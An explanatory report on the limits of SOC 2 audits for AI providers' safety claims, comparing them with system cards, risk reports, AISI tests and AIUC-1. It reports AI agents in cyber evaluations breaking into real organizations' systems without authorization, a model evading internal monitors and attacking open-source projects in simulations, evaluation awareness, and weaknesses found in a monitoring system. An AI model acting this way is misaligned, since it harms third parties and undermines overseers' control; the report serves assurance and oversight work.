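In a SOC 2 report, the auditor gives an opinion on controls. AI providers also claim that a model refuses dangerous requests, pursues the aims its developers intended (alignment), or lacks capabilities that could help someone cause severe harm. The evidence for such claims comes from other sources, mainly system cards and outside tests. A service auditor has no basis for an opinion on these claims unless the provider asks for a different kind of examination.

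### How a claim comes under the opinion

The auditor's opinion supports a claim only if four conditions hold:

- **Control.** The claim is about something the provider does to lower a risk, such as reviewing access every quarter.
- **Criteria.** At least one criterion in the categories that the provider chose applies to it.
- **Commitment.** The provider needs the control to keep a promise to customers or to meet a requirement of the system.
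- **Boundary.** The control operates within the system that the provider describes.

If a model provider promises to delete customers' conversations after 30 days, an auditor can pick some from two months ago and check that they are gone. Deletion is a control, and the confidentiality category covers the disposal of confidential information. The promise is in the contract, and the database is part of the described system.

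Suppose the provider also states that its model refuses to help anyone make a biological weapon. A refusal is model behaviour, not a control. The provider could describe its safety training as a control, but none of the five categories concerns the kind of help a model gives. The contract may not promise refusals, and the provider may exclude the models from the examined controls, as AWS did with the foundation models in Amazon Bedrock.

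*The Proposed 2027 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists 61 criteria across the five categories, 33 of them in security. Even the draft that the AICPA published in October 2026 adds AI only as guidance under general criteria, not as a separate criterion. For now, auditors treat an AI system much like any other. The audit firm Schellman says in *What Does the AICPA Require of Artificial Intelligence?* (2023, last updated April 2026) that it has no official AICPA guidance on the subject and would apply its usual principles for security and privacy controls.

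A provider and its auditor can't fill the gap with whatever criteria they like. The AICPA requires criteria to be relevant, objective, complete and measurable, meaning they must allow "reasonably consistent measurements". Two auditors who check whether an account closed within three days should get the same answer. There is no comparable test for whether a model is honest. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that reliably checking a model's internal behaviour against stated safety properties is one of the parts of AI assessment that could prove difficult.

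Auditors don't generally use the trust services criteria to report on compliance with laws or contracts either, so a clean opinion is not evidence that a provider follows an AI safety law.

Service commitments can include public statements, but they concern how a system performs for customers. In a February 2025 update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it could continue developing only models with a risk score of "high" or below after safeguards. That promise limits which models OpenAI builds, so it isn't a service commitment in this sense. If OpenAI listed it in its SOC 2 report anyway, the auditor would also need a criterion that applied to it.

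The reports may also omit promises made to a single customer. The AICPA distinguishes baseline commitments, which apply to every customer, from those made to meet one customer's needs. Providers write the system description for the common needs of many readers, according to the auditor's letter in METR's report. If a bank negotiates a clause that a chatbot will never recommend shares, it can't assume the auditor looked at that clause.

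### Which claims a report supports

The table assumes a Type 2 report on a commercial AI service that includes the security and confidentiality categories. The answers are inferences from the criteria and public reports.

| Claim | Does a typical report cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The provider encrypts stored prompts | Yes | Encryption is a common commitment, and the auditor can inspect the settings |
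| Departed staff lose access | Yes | Criterion CC6.2 requires it, and the auditor can compare leaving dates with account closures |
| The provider does not train models on customers' prompts | It could | The provider would have to list this as a commitment and have controls that keep the data out of training |
| Model weights are safe from theft | It could, in part | Controls on production systems probably protect some copies, but others may be outside the boundary |
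| Staff test and approve each new model before release | It could | Criterion CC8.1 applies if the provider treats a new model as a change to the system |
| The model's answers are accurate | No | Even processing integrity normally concerns how the system handles data |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | No | No criterion concerns refusals, though a report could cover who may switch off a safety filter |
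| The model does not deceive its users | No | No criterion concerns honesty, and researchers have no agreed way to measure it |
| The model falls below a biological-risk threshold | No | A capability is not a control, though a report could cover whether staff ran the required evaluation |

When a SOC report could cover a subject, whether it does depends on what the provider puts into its description. The subject can be close to model behaviour. KPMG's outline of a session for companies includes model reliability and bias among the AI-related risks that a company may need to monitor for its SOC report. But monitoring is a control, so an auditor could confirm that a provider measured bias every month without judging whether the model was fair.

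### Refusals, deception and dangerous capabilities

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers and divides the risks into four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour (including misalignment), information security, and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. SOC 2 reports mainly concern information security. The other risks need different criteria and methods.

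Auditors often test a control on a small sample. This works reasonably well for routine tasks such as closing accounts, but an attacker seeking dangerous help from a model doesn't behave like a random sample. Suppose a model has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of answering each dangerous request it should refuse. A tester who tried 25 requests would have about a 97.5 percent chance of seeing no failures (0.999^25 ≈ 0.975), while an attacker who tried 5,000 would have more than a 99 percent chance of at least one success. The tester could therefore accurately report "no exceptions noted" even though a persistent attacker would very likely succeed.

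Tests for dangerous capabilities also differ from an auditor's usual work. Evaluators may need a version of the model with few safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model can do. As Brundage and colleagues explain, the worst behaviour evaluators find is only a lower bound on what the model could do. If a model does poorly on a test, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have tried hard enough. Telling the two apart takes expertise in a subject such as virology, which an accounting firm has no reason to have on a SOC 2 team.

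Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it. A SOC 2 report typically reaches readers weeks or months after the end of the period it covers.

### Processing integrity and wrong answers

Processing integrity is the category most likely to mislead a reader about model behaviour. The AICPA says it addresses whether systems "achieve the aim or purpose for which they exist", and a chatbot that invents a refund policy seems to fail that test.

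The auditor judges the system against the provider's own commitments. If a provider promises to run a model and warns customers that its answers may be wrong, a wrong answer does not break that promise.

Suppose a shopper asks the chatbot of Pennant, the invented company, how long the shop accepts returns. The model provider's system receives the whole question, sends it to the model Pennant selected, returns the full answer within a second and charges the right amount. The system has processed the request correctly, even though the answer is 60 days and the shop allows only 30. If the system had cut off half the question or returned an answer meant for another shop, the auditor would have had a processing failure to consider.

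The category can cover wrong outputs when the task is narrow and the company makes a specific commitment. For example, a company might sell software that reads invoices with AI and commit to extracting the right total 99 percent of the time. Its staff could compare a weekly sample of results with the original invoices, and an auditor could test that control because every invoice has a correct total. For most of what people ask an open-ended chatbot, there is no comparable correct answer to check against.

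Schellman advises against using AI to generate financial statements directly, because an AI system often gives a "best guess" and financial statements have to be right every time.

Many buyers won't encounter the category because reports such as OpenAI's leave it out. In its compliance matrix, OpenAI describes ChatGPT for Healthcare as having "trusted clinical search" in the same row as a SOC 2 mark. The mark does not mean that an auditor has assessed the medical answers.

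### Model releases as changes

A new model can alter the behaviour of every product customers have built on it, so a provider has good reason to treat each release as a change under criterion CC8.1. If the provider does so, an auditor can check the test results and approvals for a sample of releases.

An auditor could come close to assessing a safety claim. If the provider's procedure requires a dangerous-capability evaluation before release, the auditor could check the records to see whether staff had run it and whether someone had signed off on the result.

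An auditor can confirm that staff followed an evaluation procedure without judging whether the evaluation is good. For example, a provider might test for biological risk with 200 multiple-choice questions and set its threshold at 80 percent. If the model scores 71 percent, a manager approves the release, and both records are in order, the auditor has no exception to report. A biologist might still object that multiple-choice questions reveal little about whether the model could guide someone through laboratory work.

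A provider may also define "change" narrowly. It could require formal approval for new models but not for revisions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) or to safety filter settings. Brundage and colleagues list providers' unannounced switches to weaker or compressed models under heavy load among the practical obstacles for outside evaluators. An auditor who sampled a list of software releases might never see such a switch. Readers of a report should therefore check which events the provider counts as changes before relying on the test results.

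### Model weights

Model weights are a borderline case because the criteria suit them well. The AICPA's definition of security includes controls against theft and other unauthorized removal of information, and its definition of confidentiality extends to trade secrets and intellectual property. Weights are files, and an auditor can check who has permission to copy them.

Whether a report covers a particular copy of a model depends on the provider's commitments and the system boundary. A typical examination probably covers the copies that answer customers' questions but may leave out those on training clusters.

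A provider could choose a wider scope, because the AICPA allows accountants to apply the criteria to a particular type of information across a company's systems. For example, it could commission an examination of the controls over every copy of its model weights.

Even such an examination would not show how strong an attacker the controls could stop. The auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the provider meets its commitments, but a commitment to "restrict access" does not specify whether the threat is a careless employee or a foreign intelligence service. Penetration tests help but can't settle the question, because, as Brundage and colleagues note, a real state-level attacker might succeed where a simulated one failed.

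Attackers can also copy much of a model's ability without taking the weights, by sending it many questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation. Each request may come from a paying customer with a valid key, so the copying can go on even when every access control works. *AI Security Priorities* names distillation as a risk that does not fit existing audit procedures, along with training data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.

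### Controls as indirect evidence of safety

A provider might accept all this and still argue that its SOC 2 report is indirect evidence that its model is safe, because safety depends on the organization as well as the model. A company that can't control who changes its live systems can't be sure its safety filter is switched on, and a thief who takes the weights can remove the safeguards. A company that follows its rules on access may also be more likely to follow its rules on evaluations. Brundage and colleagues give this argument some support. They hold that testing a model alone is insufficient because risk also comes from hardware, surrounding software and the company's governance.

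A clean report does little to distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, although the argument is right that these controls matter. OpenAI's latest report contains one opinion covering the API Platform for twelve months, regardless of which models the platform offered in that time. The auditor could reach the same opinion about the controls around an honest model and a deceptive one, because strict access rules would protect both from tampering.

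Brundage and colleagues suggest treating a system card as the equivalent of a company's financial statements, and its safety and security measures as the equivalent of internal controls. A SOC 2 auditor examines some of these controls but gives no opinion on the system card, whereas a financial auditor gives one on the financial statements.

The evidence that specialists use for claims about behaviour is also different. In a review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR (2025) sorts the company's public evidence into seven kinds:

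- results of general capability evaluations
- results of evaluations for specific threats
- a pilot alignment audit
- trials with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait
- the observed behaviour of deployed models
- similarity to earlier models
- the safeguards in place

A SOC 2 report could add something on safeguards, and very little on the rest.

Even for safeguards, a standard control test may miss weaknesses. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its AI agents for misbehaviour and that staff respond to alerts. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks in 2026 trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system for misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A review of alert records probably would not have revealed them, because those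 records don't include misbehaviour that failed to trigger an alert.

Readers can learn more about safety from a SOC 2 report that identifies a problem than from one that doesn't. If an auditor found that engineers could replace the live model without approval, readers would have reason to doubt that published safety results applied to the model customers were using. If the auditor found no such problem, readers could be more confident that the results applied to that model, but they would still have to evaluate the results.

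### What outsiders cannot rule out

OpenAI's scope matrix, its portal notices and the public reports discussed earlier contain no claim that an auditor assessed a model's alignment or dangerous capabilities. OpenAI introduces the matrix with a reference to "security and privacy controls", which fits the argument based on the criteria.

An outsider still can't rule out that a restricted report includes such a claim. Under terms like those on Salesforce's site, a customer who found one could not publish it. SOC 2 reports can also cover more than the trust services criteria. Microsoft's Azure report also covers the Cloud Security Alliance's controls and Germany's C5 standard, and an AI provider could add requirements about models in the same way.

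This seems unlikely at present, for two reasons. First, a provider whose auditor had examined its safety claims would have a strong incentive to advertise the fact. Second, in October 2026 the AICPA announced a separate certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, a claim that would be hard to defend if SOC 2 reports already provided such a review.

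If a reader with access does find a sentence about model safety, its place in the report matters. The AICPA has one set of criteria for judging the system description and another for judging the controls, as the comparison on the Department of Labor's website shows. Take the sentence "We evaluate every model for dangerous capabilities before release":

- In the system description, it is evidence that the provider has such a process.
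- Among the controls in a Type 2 report, with a test and a result beside it, it is evidence of whether staff followed the process.
- In the "other information" at the end, it is only the provider's own statement.

A mention of evaluations in any of these places would not be evidence that the evaluations were good or that the models passed. If a salesperson says the SOC 2 report covers model safety, the customer can ask which criterion the auditor used and what the auditor tested.

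## Where providers make safety claims and who checks them

AI providers make most of their claims about model behaviour and dangerous capabilities in public documents. In these documents, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose far more about the risks of their models than they disclose publicly about their SOC 2 reports. It is harder to find out whether anyone outside the company has checked a particular claim.

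### Where the claims appear

**System cards** describe one model or a small family. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3, the day it released the model. The card covers refusals, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), alignment and the treatment of users under 18.

Some of the findings are unfavourable. OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers tell it to.

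System cards can change after release. OpenAI revised this one on three dates in September, once to correct health-benchmark scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. Anyone who relies on a card should save a dated copy.

**Safety frameworks** set out which capabilities a company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Each company can revise its own thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists updates to two, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons.

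**Risk reports** present a company's argument about the danger from its models. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic bases its case on misalignment on eight numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists limitations. The report covers an unreleased model called "Model 2", whereas none of the public SOC scope lists mentions unreleased models. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is not an outside check.

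**Transparency pages** give figures on enforcement. Anthropic reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that it banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received about 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans. The figures show that Anthropic enforces its rules, but not how often Claude answers a request it should refuse.

### How they compare with a SOC 2 report

Outside organizations also test models and publish the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is one of the most active. The table compares its tests with a SOC 2 report and two documents from the companies themselves.

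| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | System card | Risk report | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the criteria | The AICPA, though the provider's own commitments matter too | The developer | The developer | AISI, though it may compare its results with a developer's threshold |
| Who tests | An independent accounting firm | Mainly the developer, with outside testers for some results | Mainly the developer | AISI |
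| What period it covers | Several months, often twelve | One model around its release, with later revisions | Events up to a cut-off date | A few days or weeks with one version of a model |
| Who may read it | Customers and other specified readers | Anyone | Anyone, apart from redacted passages | Anyone, if AISI publishes it |
| Who signs | The accounting firm | No auditor; the developer publishes it | No auditor; the developer publishes it | No auditor; AISI publishes it |

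A system card can mix the developer's own tests with outside ones, so a reader has to check who produced each result. For example, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, to test Astra's resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). That collaboration doesn't support OpenAI's other claims about Astra.

Risk reports can also go out of date faster than SOC 2 reports. A SOC 2 report describes controls that may stay the same for years, while a developer can release a more capable model within weeks of a risk report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the August report's cut-off as July 15, 2026, and thinks a month's delay is now quite long, though it is short by SOC 2 standards.

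### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had rated earlier models "High" for cybersecurity. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out the next level, "Critical", for Astra. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), two days before the release. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

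- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

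The trade publication State of AI objected in *Your AI Vendor Is Issuing Its Own SOC 2* (2026) that OpenAI had written the framework for Astra's rating, set the threshold, run the evaluations and announced the result. It argued that the rating had none of the outside checks behind a SOC 2 report, so a buyer had nothing to put in a risk file.

SOC 2 is less independent than the comparison suggests, because the provider chooses the system examined, the categories and the auditor. Astra also had some outside testing. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the evaluator's hard challenges rose from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent for Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult group, Elite. These scores confirm a large improvement but don't show whether Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold.

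The main point of the objection still holds. A customer who read the rating in September had to trust OpenAI's judgement of where the threshold was and whether Astra had crossed it.

On December 1, almost three months after the release, AISI published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the institute did not deliberately plant a way in.

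Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are most directly relevant to the second condition, because the models had to find their own route through a well-protected network, and less relevant to the first, which concerns flaws in many real systems.

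The test was easier than a real attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that no defenders were active and that a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get Astra to do.

AISI's test gives buyers independent evidence that Astra is as capable as OpenAI said, but OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical. The test does not settle a second claim in OpenAI's announcement, that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI cites its own tests for that claim, in which Astra refused 91.5 percent of jailbreak attempts seeking forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, are meant to catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

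A high rating is also easier to believe. It obliged OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and restrict access, although it also advertises a powerful product. A rating just below a threshold would deserve more suspicion because it spares the company those delays and restrictions, and it is also harder to confirm. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power in a test changes the measured capability, so a model may stay below a threshold only because the testers stopped early.

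**Alignment.** OpenAI also called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Its evidence included a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did.

AISI's results from late September were less reassuring. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source software projects without permission in 29.2% of simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models did (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

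Both results can be correct, because the models faced different situations, and an outside tester can try situations that the developer did not choose. OpenAI had added a warning to the system card on September 9 that the absence of failures in its tests does not establish reliability across settings. But a buyer who had read only OpenAI's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol would have expected Astra to do better in AISI's simulations, not worse.

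### Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A buyer therefore needs to know whether a safety claim is about the model alone or the model with Fable's safeguards.

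The news site Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low. In its system card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had already changed its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low rather than very low". It was less certain of the risk after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations.

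*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the November alignment risk assessment as a "delta", meaning an update on what has changed. Readers therefore also need the August risk report to follow the full argument.

METR provided some outside evidence. Mowshowitz lists a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities as part of the system card. A capability test can show how much harm a misaligned model could do, but not whether the model is misaligned. METR's involvement therefore doesn't establish that an outsider agreed with the "low" rating for alignment risk.

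That rating depends partly on how Mythos 5.2 behaved in tests, and the model often appears to recognize when it is being tested. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that a model was treating a situation as a test and letting that influence a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such signs in 43 percent of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests of Mythos 5.2, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

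cheema credits Anthropic with measuring this awareness but criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of its effect. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it believes that nothing real is at stake. Without an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the results or in which direction.

Testing a model creates new evidence, and the test itself can influence the model's behaviour. An accountant testing access controls rarely has this difficulty, because the records of when former employees' accounts closed already exist. Staff could forge those records, but they can't change when the accounts closed.

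### Agents that reached other organizations' systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had gone beyond the tests and affected real organizations.

- **OpenAI and Hugging Face.** OpenAI reports that agents taking one of its cyber evaluations compromised the systems of another company. The incident is known by the name of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved.
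- **Anthropic's four incidents.** In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. An outside partner had built the evaluations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them.
- **AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5.** Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an evaluation that AISI ran with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organizations.

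A customer might expect to find these incidents in a SOC 2 report. The public dates and scope lists give only a partial answer.

| Incident | Date | Within a published SOC 2 period? | Systems in a published scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No later than July 2026 | Yes if it happened by June 30; no if it happened in July | OpenAI lists products, not evaluation systems |
| Anthropic's four incidents | One in January 2026; Anthropic disclosed the other three on July 30 | Unknown, because Anthropic's period is not public | Anthropic's public scope refers to commercial products |
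| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | Before August 4, 2026, when AISI reported it | Unknown, for the same reason | No; AISI ran the test |

State of AI reports that two members of Congress cited the first incident when they introduced a bill in July, so the incident happened in July or earlier. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 period ended on June 30, so a few days could determine whether the incident falls within it. METR's brief independent investigation, published on August 26, may give the exact date.

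Even an incident within the period the report covers might not appear in it. The AICPA's criteria for system descriptions call for providers to disclose incidents that resulted from failed controls or seriously breached the provider's commitments. But those commitments mainly protect customers of the system examined. If an AI agent in a separate test environment breaks into another company, the provider may have caused serious harm without breaching a commitment to any customer.

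Outsiders also can't tell whether OpenAI's or Anthropic's full system description includes evaluation systems, or whether the test environments shared any infrastructure with commercial products. Someone with access to the report can check three things:

- whether the description mentions the incident, including in any note on events after the period ended
- whether it places evaluation and training systems inside or outside the boundary
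- whether the auditor found exceptions in shared controls, such as those that restrict network connections

A report that doesn't mention the incident is weak evidence that the provider's test environments are safe, because the auditor may never have examined them.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows the value of outside review. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. It missed a fourth, from January, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside organization. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

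AISI disclosed the incident in its own test of Mythos 5, later described changes to the security of its evaluations, and in October published an investigation of why the model had acted as it did. An outside tester can create risks as well as find them, so a buyer who values independent testing has reason to ask how the tester contains agents.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen isolation, network controls and monitoring. For Astra, OpenAI also encrypted saved copies of the model and required it to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it. These measures are controls in the accountant's sense, and an auditor could test most of them. OpenAI describes them in its system card, which includes no auditor's opinion on whether they worked.

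### Legal duties to have claims checked

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, according to an analysis that State of AI cites. Laws can still require companies to publish information, or can give regulators the power to check it.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to document attempts to make them misbehave. Providers may use their own testers or outside ones. As an outside check, the Act also allows the European Commission to evaluate a model itself, with the help of independent experts, but the Commission decides when to do so.

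California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose to what extent outside evaluators helped assess their models. It doesn't require them to hire an outside auditor. Readers with compliance duties may need to check for later amendments and for laws elsewhere.

Two other legal duties, one in force and one proposed, do not amount to outside review of a safety rating such as "Critical". Anthropic publishes reports under the EU's Digital Services Act for some features of Claude.ai, but they concern content moderation and complaints. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill that followed the Hugging Face incident, would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their systems and to report incidents.

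A buyer can also use a contract to seek outside checks. State of AI suggests asking a vendor who else has examined its capability rating and requesting a statement from that assessor, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. It recommends a clause requiring the vendor to give written notice before changing its safety framework. For Astra, a buyer could now cite AISI's published results on cyber capability, but would still have to ask OpenAI who outside the company had tested the safeguards.

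## How AI claims could be added to a SOC examination

Accountants could examine claims about a model's behaviour in three ways. The AICPA could add model behaviour to the trust services criteria, a provider could have its auditor apply a second standard in the same SOC 2 examination, or the provider could commission a separate examination of one claim. The statement an accountant could sign differs a good deal among the three.

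| Route | Position in December 2026 | What an accountant could report about dangerous cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Revised SOC 2 criteria | Draft, open for comment | Staff monitor the model and respond to attempts to manipulate it |
| SOC 2 with an added standard | Pilot | An AI product has safeguards against misuse that meet the added standard |
| Separate examination | Possible under existing standards | One version of a model refused a stated share of a set of test requests on a stated date |

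### The 2026 drafts

The AICPA's October 2026 draft of revised trust services criteria contains new points of focus, the guidance listed under each criterion. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, lists their subjects:

- how a company governs its use of AI
- how it monitors its models
- attempts to manipulate a model through prompts
- poisoned data
- telling people when AI produced an output
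- how a company handles training data
- the risks of letting software make decisions automatically

Model monitoring and prompt manipulation are the items in the list most closely related to model behaviour. Suppose a provider tests every week whether its model obeys malicious instructions hidden in documents. The model obeys 8 percent of them, and a manager reviews the figure and assigns an engineer to reduce it. An auditor could conclude that the monitoring control worked. Nothing in the list suggests that the AICPA would set a maximum rate, so the auditor would have no basis for calling 8 percent too high.

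The additions could still improve reports. An auditor who has never asked a provider about prompt manipulation would have a reason to do so, and the answer might lead to a new control in the report. But points of focus are optional, so a buyer could not assume that a clean opinion covered all seven subjects.

The draft would also merge some criteria and remove others. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a training session, describes a move to criteria designed specifically for SOC 2 and SOC 3. Accountants can currently also use the trust services criteria for other examinations, such as one covering every copy of a company's model weights. A provider that wants such an examination should check whether the new criteria would still suit it.

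The AICPA is accepting comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the draft, the criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027. Providers may adopt them earlier, but some customers may not see a report under the new criteria until well into 2028.

In November the AICPA also proposed an update to its description criteria, which govern what a provider must include in its system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The AICPA presents this as a general update. Readers interested in AI could check whether the draft requires providers to name the models in a service and the companies that operate them. Such a requirement would help a customer of Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, whose questions may go to OpenAI or Anthropic.

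Better descriptions alone would not lead auditors to give an opinion on a model's behaviour, because an auditor could confirm that a provider uses the model it names without testing what the model does. Auditors would have to test behaviour only if the AICPA required providers to include a measured result, such as a refusal rate, in the description.

### SOC 2 combined with AIUC-1

A provider could add AI claims to a SOC 2 report without waiting for new trust services criteria, because the report can include other requirements. Such a report is often called "SOC 2+". The security company Palo Alto Networks offers one that adds the HIPAA security rule.

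The AICPA's October 2026 offering with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) applies the same idea to AI agents, systems that use software tools to act with some independence. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as combining SOC 2 with AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for agents. The offering is in a pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

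Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by the first audit firm that AIUC authorized, sets out the standard's six domains:

| Domain | Examples of what an assessment covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of customer data, unauthorized training |
| Security | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, access controls |
| Safety | Harmful outputs, human review of flagged answers |
| Reliability | Hallucinations (false statements a model presents as fact), unauthorized use of tools |
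| Accountability | Approval of changes, plans for failures, checks on suppliers |
| Society | Safeguards against cyberattacks and threats to national security |

Outside auditors assess the controls, while AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the material and issues the certificate, according to AIUC's July 2026 *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every quarter.

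The outside auditors for AIUC-1 include the accounting firm Sensiba, which announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026), and the standards body BSI, which audits operational controls. A licensed accountant still has to sign any SOC 2 opinion that accompanies the certificate.

Suppose Pennant, the invented chatbot company, lets its chatbot issue refunds, a case similar to one AIUC uses to illustrate its standard. The auditor would check which payment tools the chatbot may use, how much it may refund and whether Pennant keeps records of each action. AIUC would then try to make the chatbot issue a refund it should not. An ordinary SOC 2 auditor might check the same payment limits, but would have no obvious reason to try to talk the chatbot into breaking them.

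**Who has it.** The companies below announced AIUC-1 certificates during 2026, before any full launch of the joint offering.

| Company | What it does | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldguide (2026) | Sells an AI platform for auditors and advisers | Also has a separate SOC 2 Type 2 report |
| KPMG (2026) | Accounting firm, certified for its aIQ Capture platform | More than 900 technical tests |
| BlackLine | Sells software for financial operations | Announced on November 18 |

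*BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that BlackLine describes itself as the first platform of its kind to earn the certificate. None of the three is a major developer of language models. AIUC certifies particular agents in particular setups, and argues that assessing the underlying model can't show whether a company has configured its agent safely.

Conversely, if Pennant earned a certificate for a chatbot that runs on Claude, the certificate would not support a general claim about Claude, because the result would depend on Pennant's instructions, tools and spending limits as well as the model.

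A buyer can learn little from the number of tests behind an AIUC-1 certificate without the failure rate and the passing score. AIUC-1 may also not require a measured result for the most dangerous kinds of misuse. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the control on cyberattacks is to "implement or document guardrails". A company might therefore satisfy it by describing its safeguards in writing, without reporting how often its agent refuses to help with an attack.

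In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Zeltser similarly warns that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains. AIUC does list outside tests for harmful outputs, so the evidence varies by control. Zeltser advises buyers to ask what tests the assessors ran in those two domains and to request the latest quarterly results.

Zeltser also objects that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which system counts as one, and that the company chooses its own auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this arrangement creates conflicts of interest at every step, and compares it to the credit-rating agencies that rated their own paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis.

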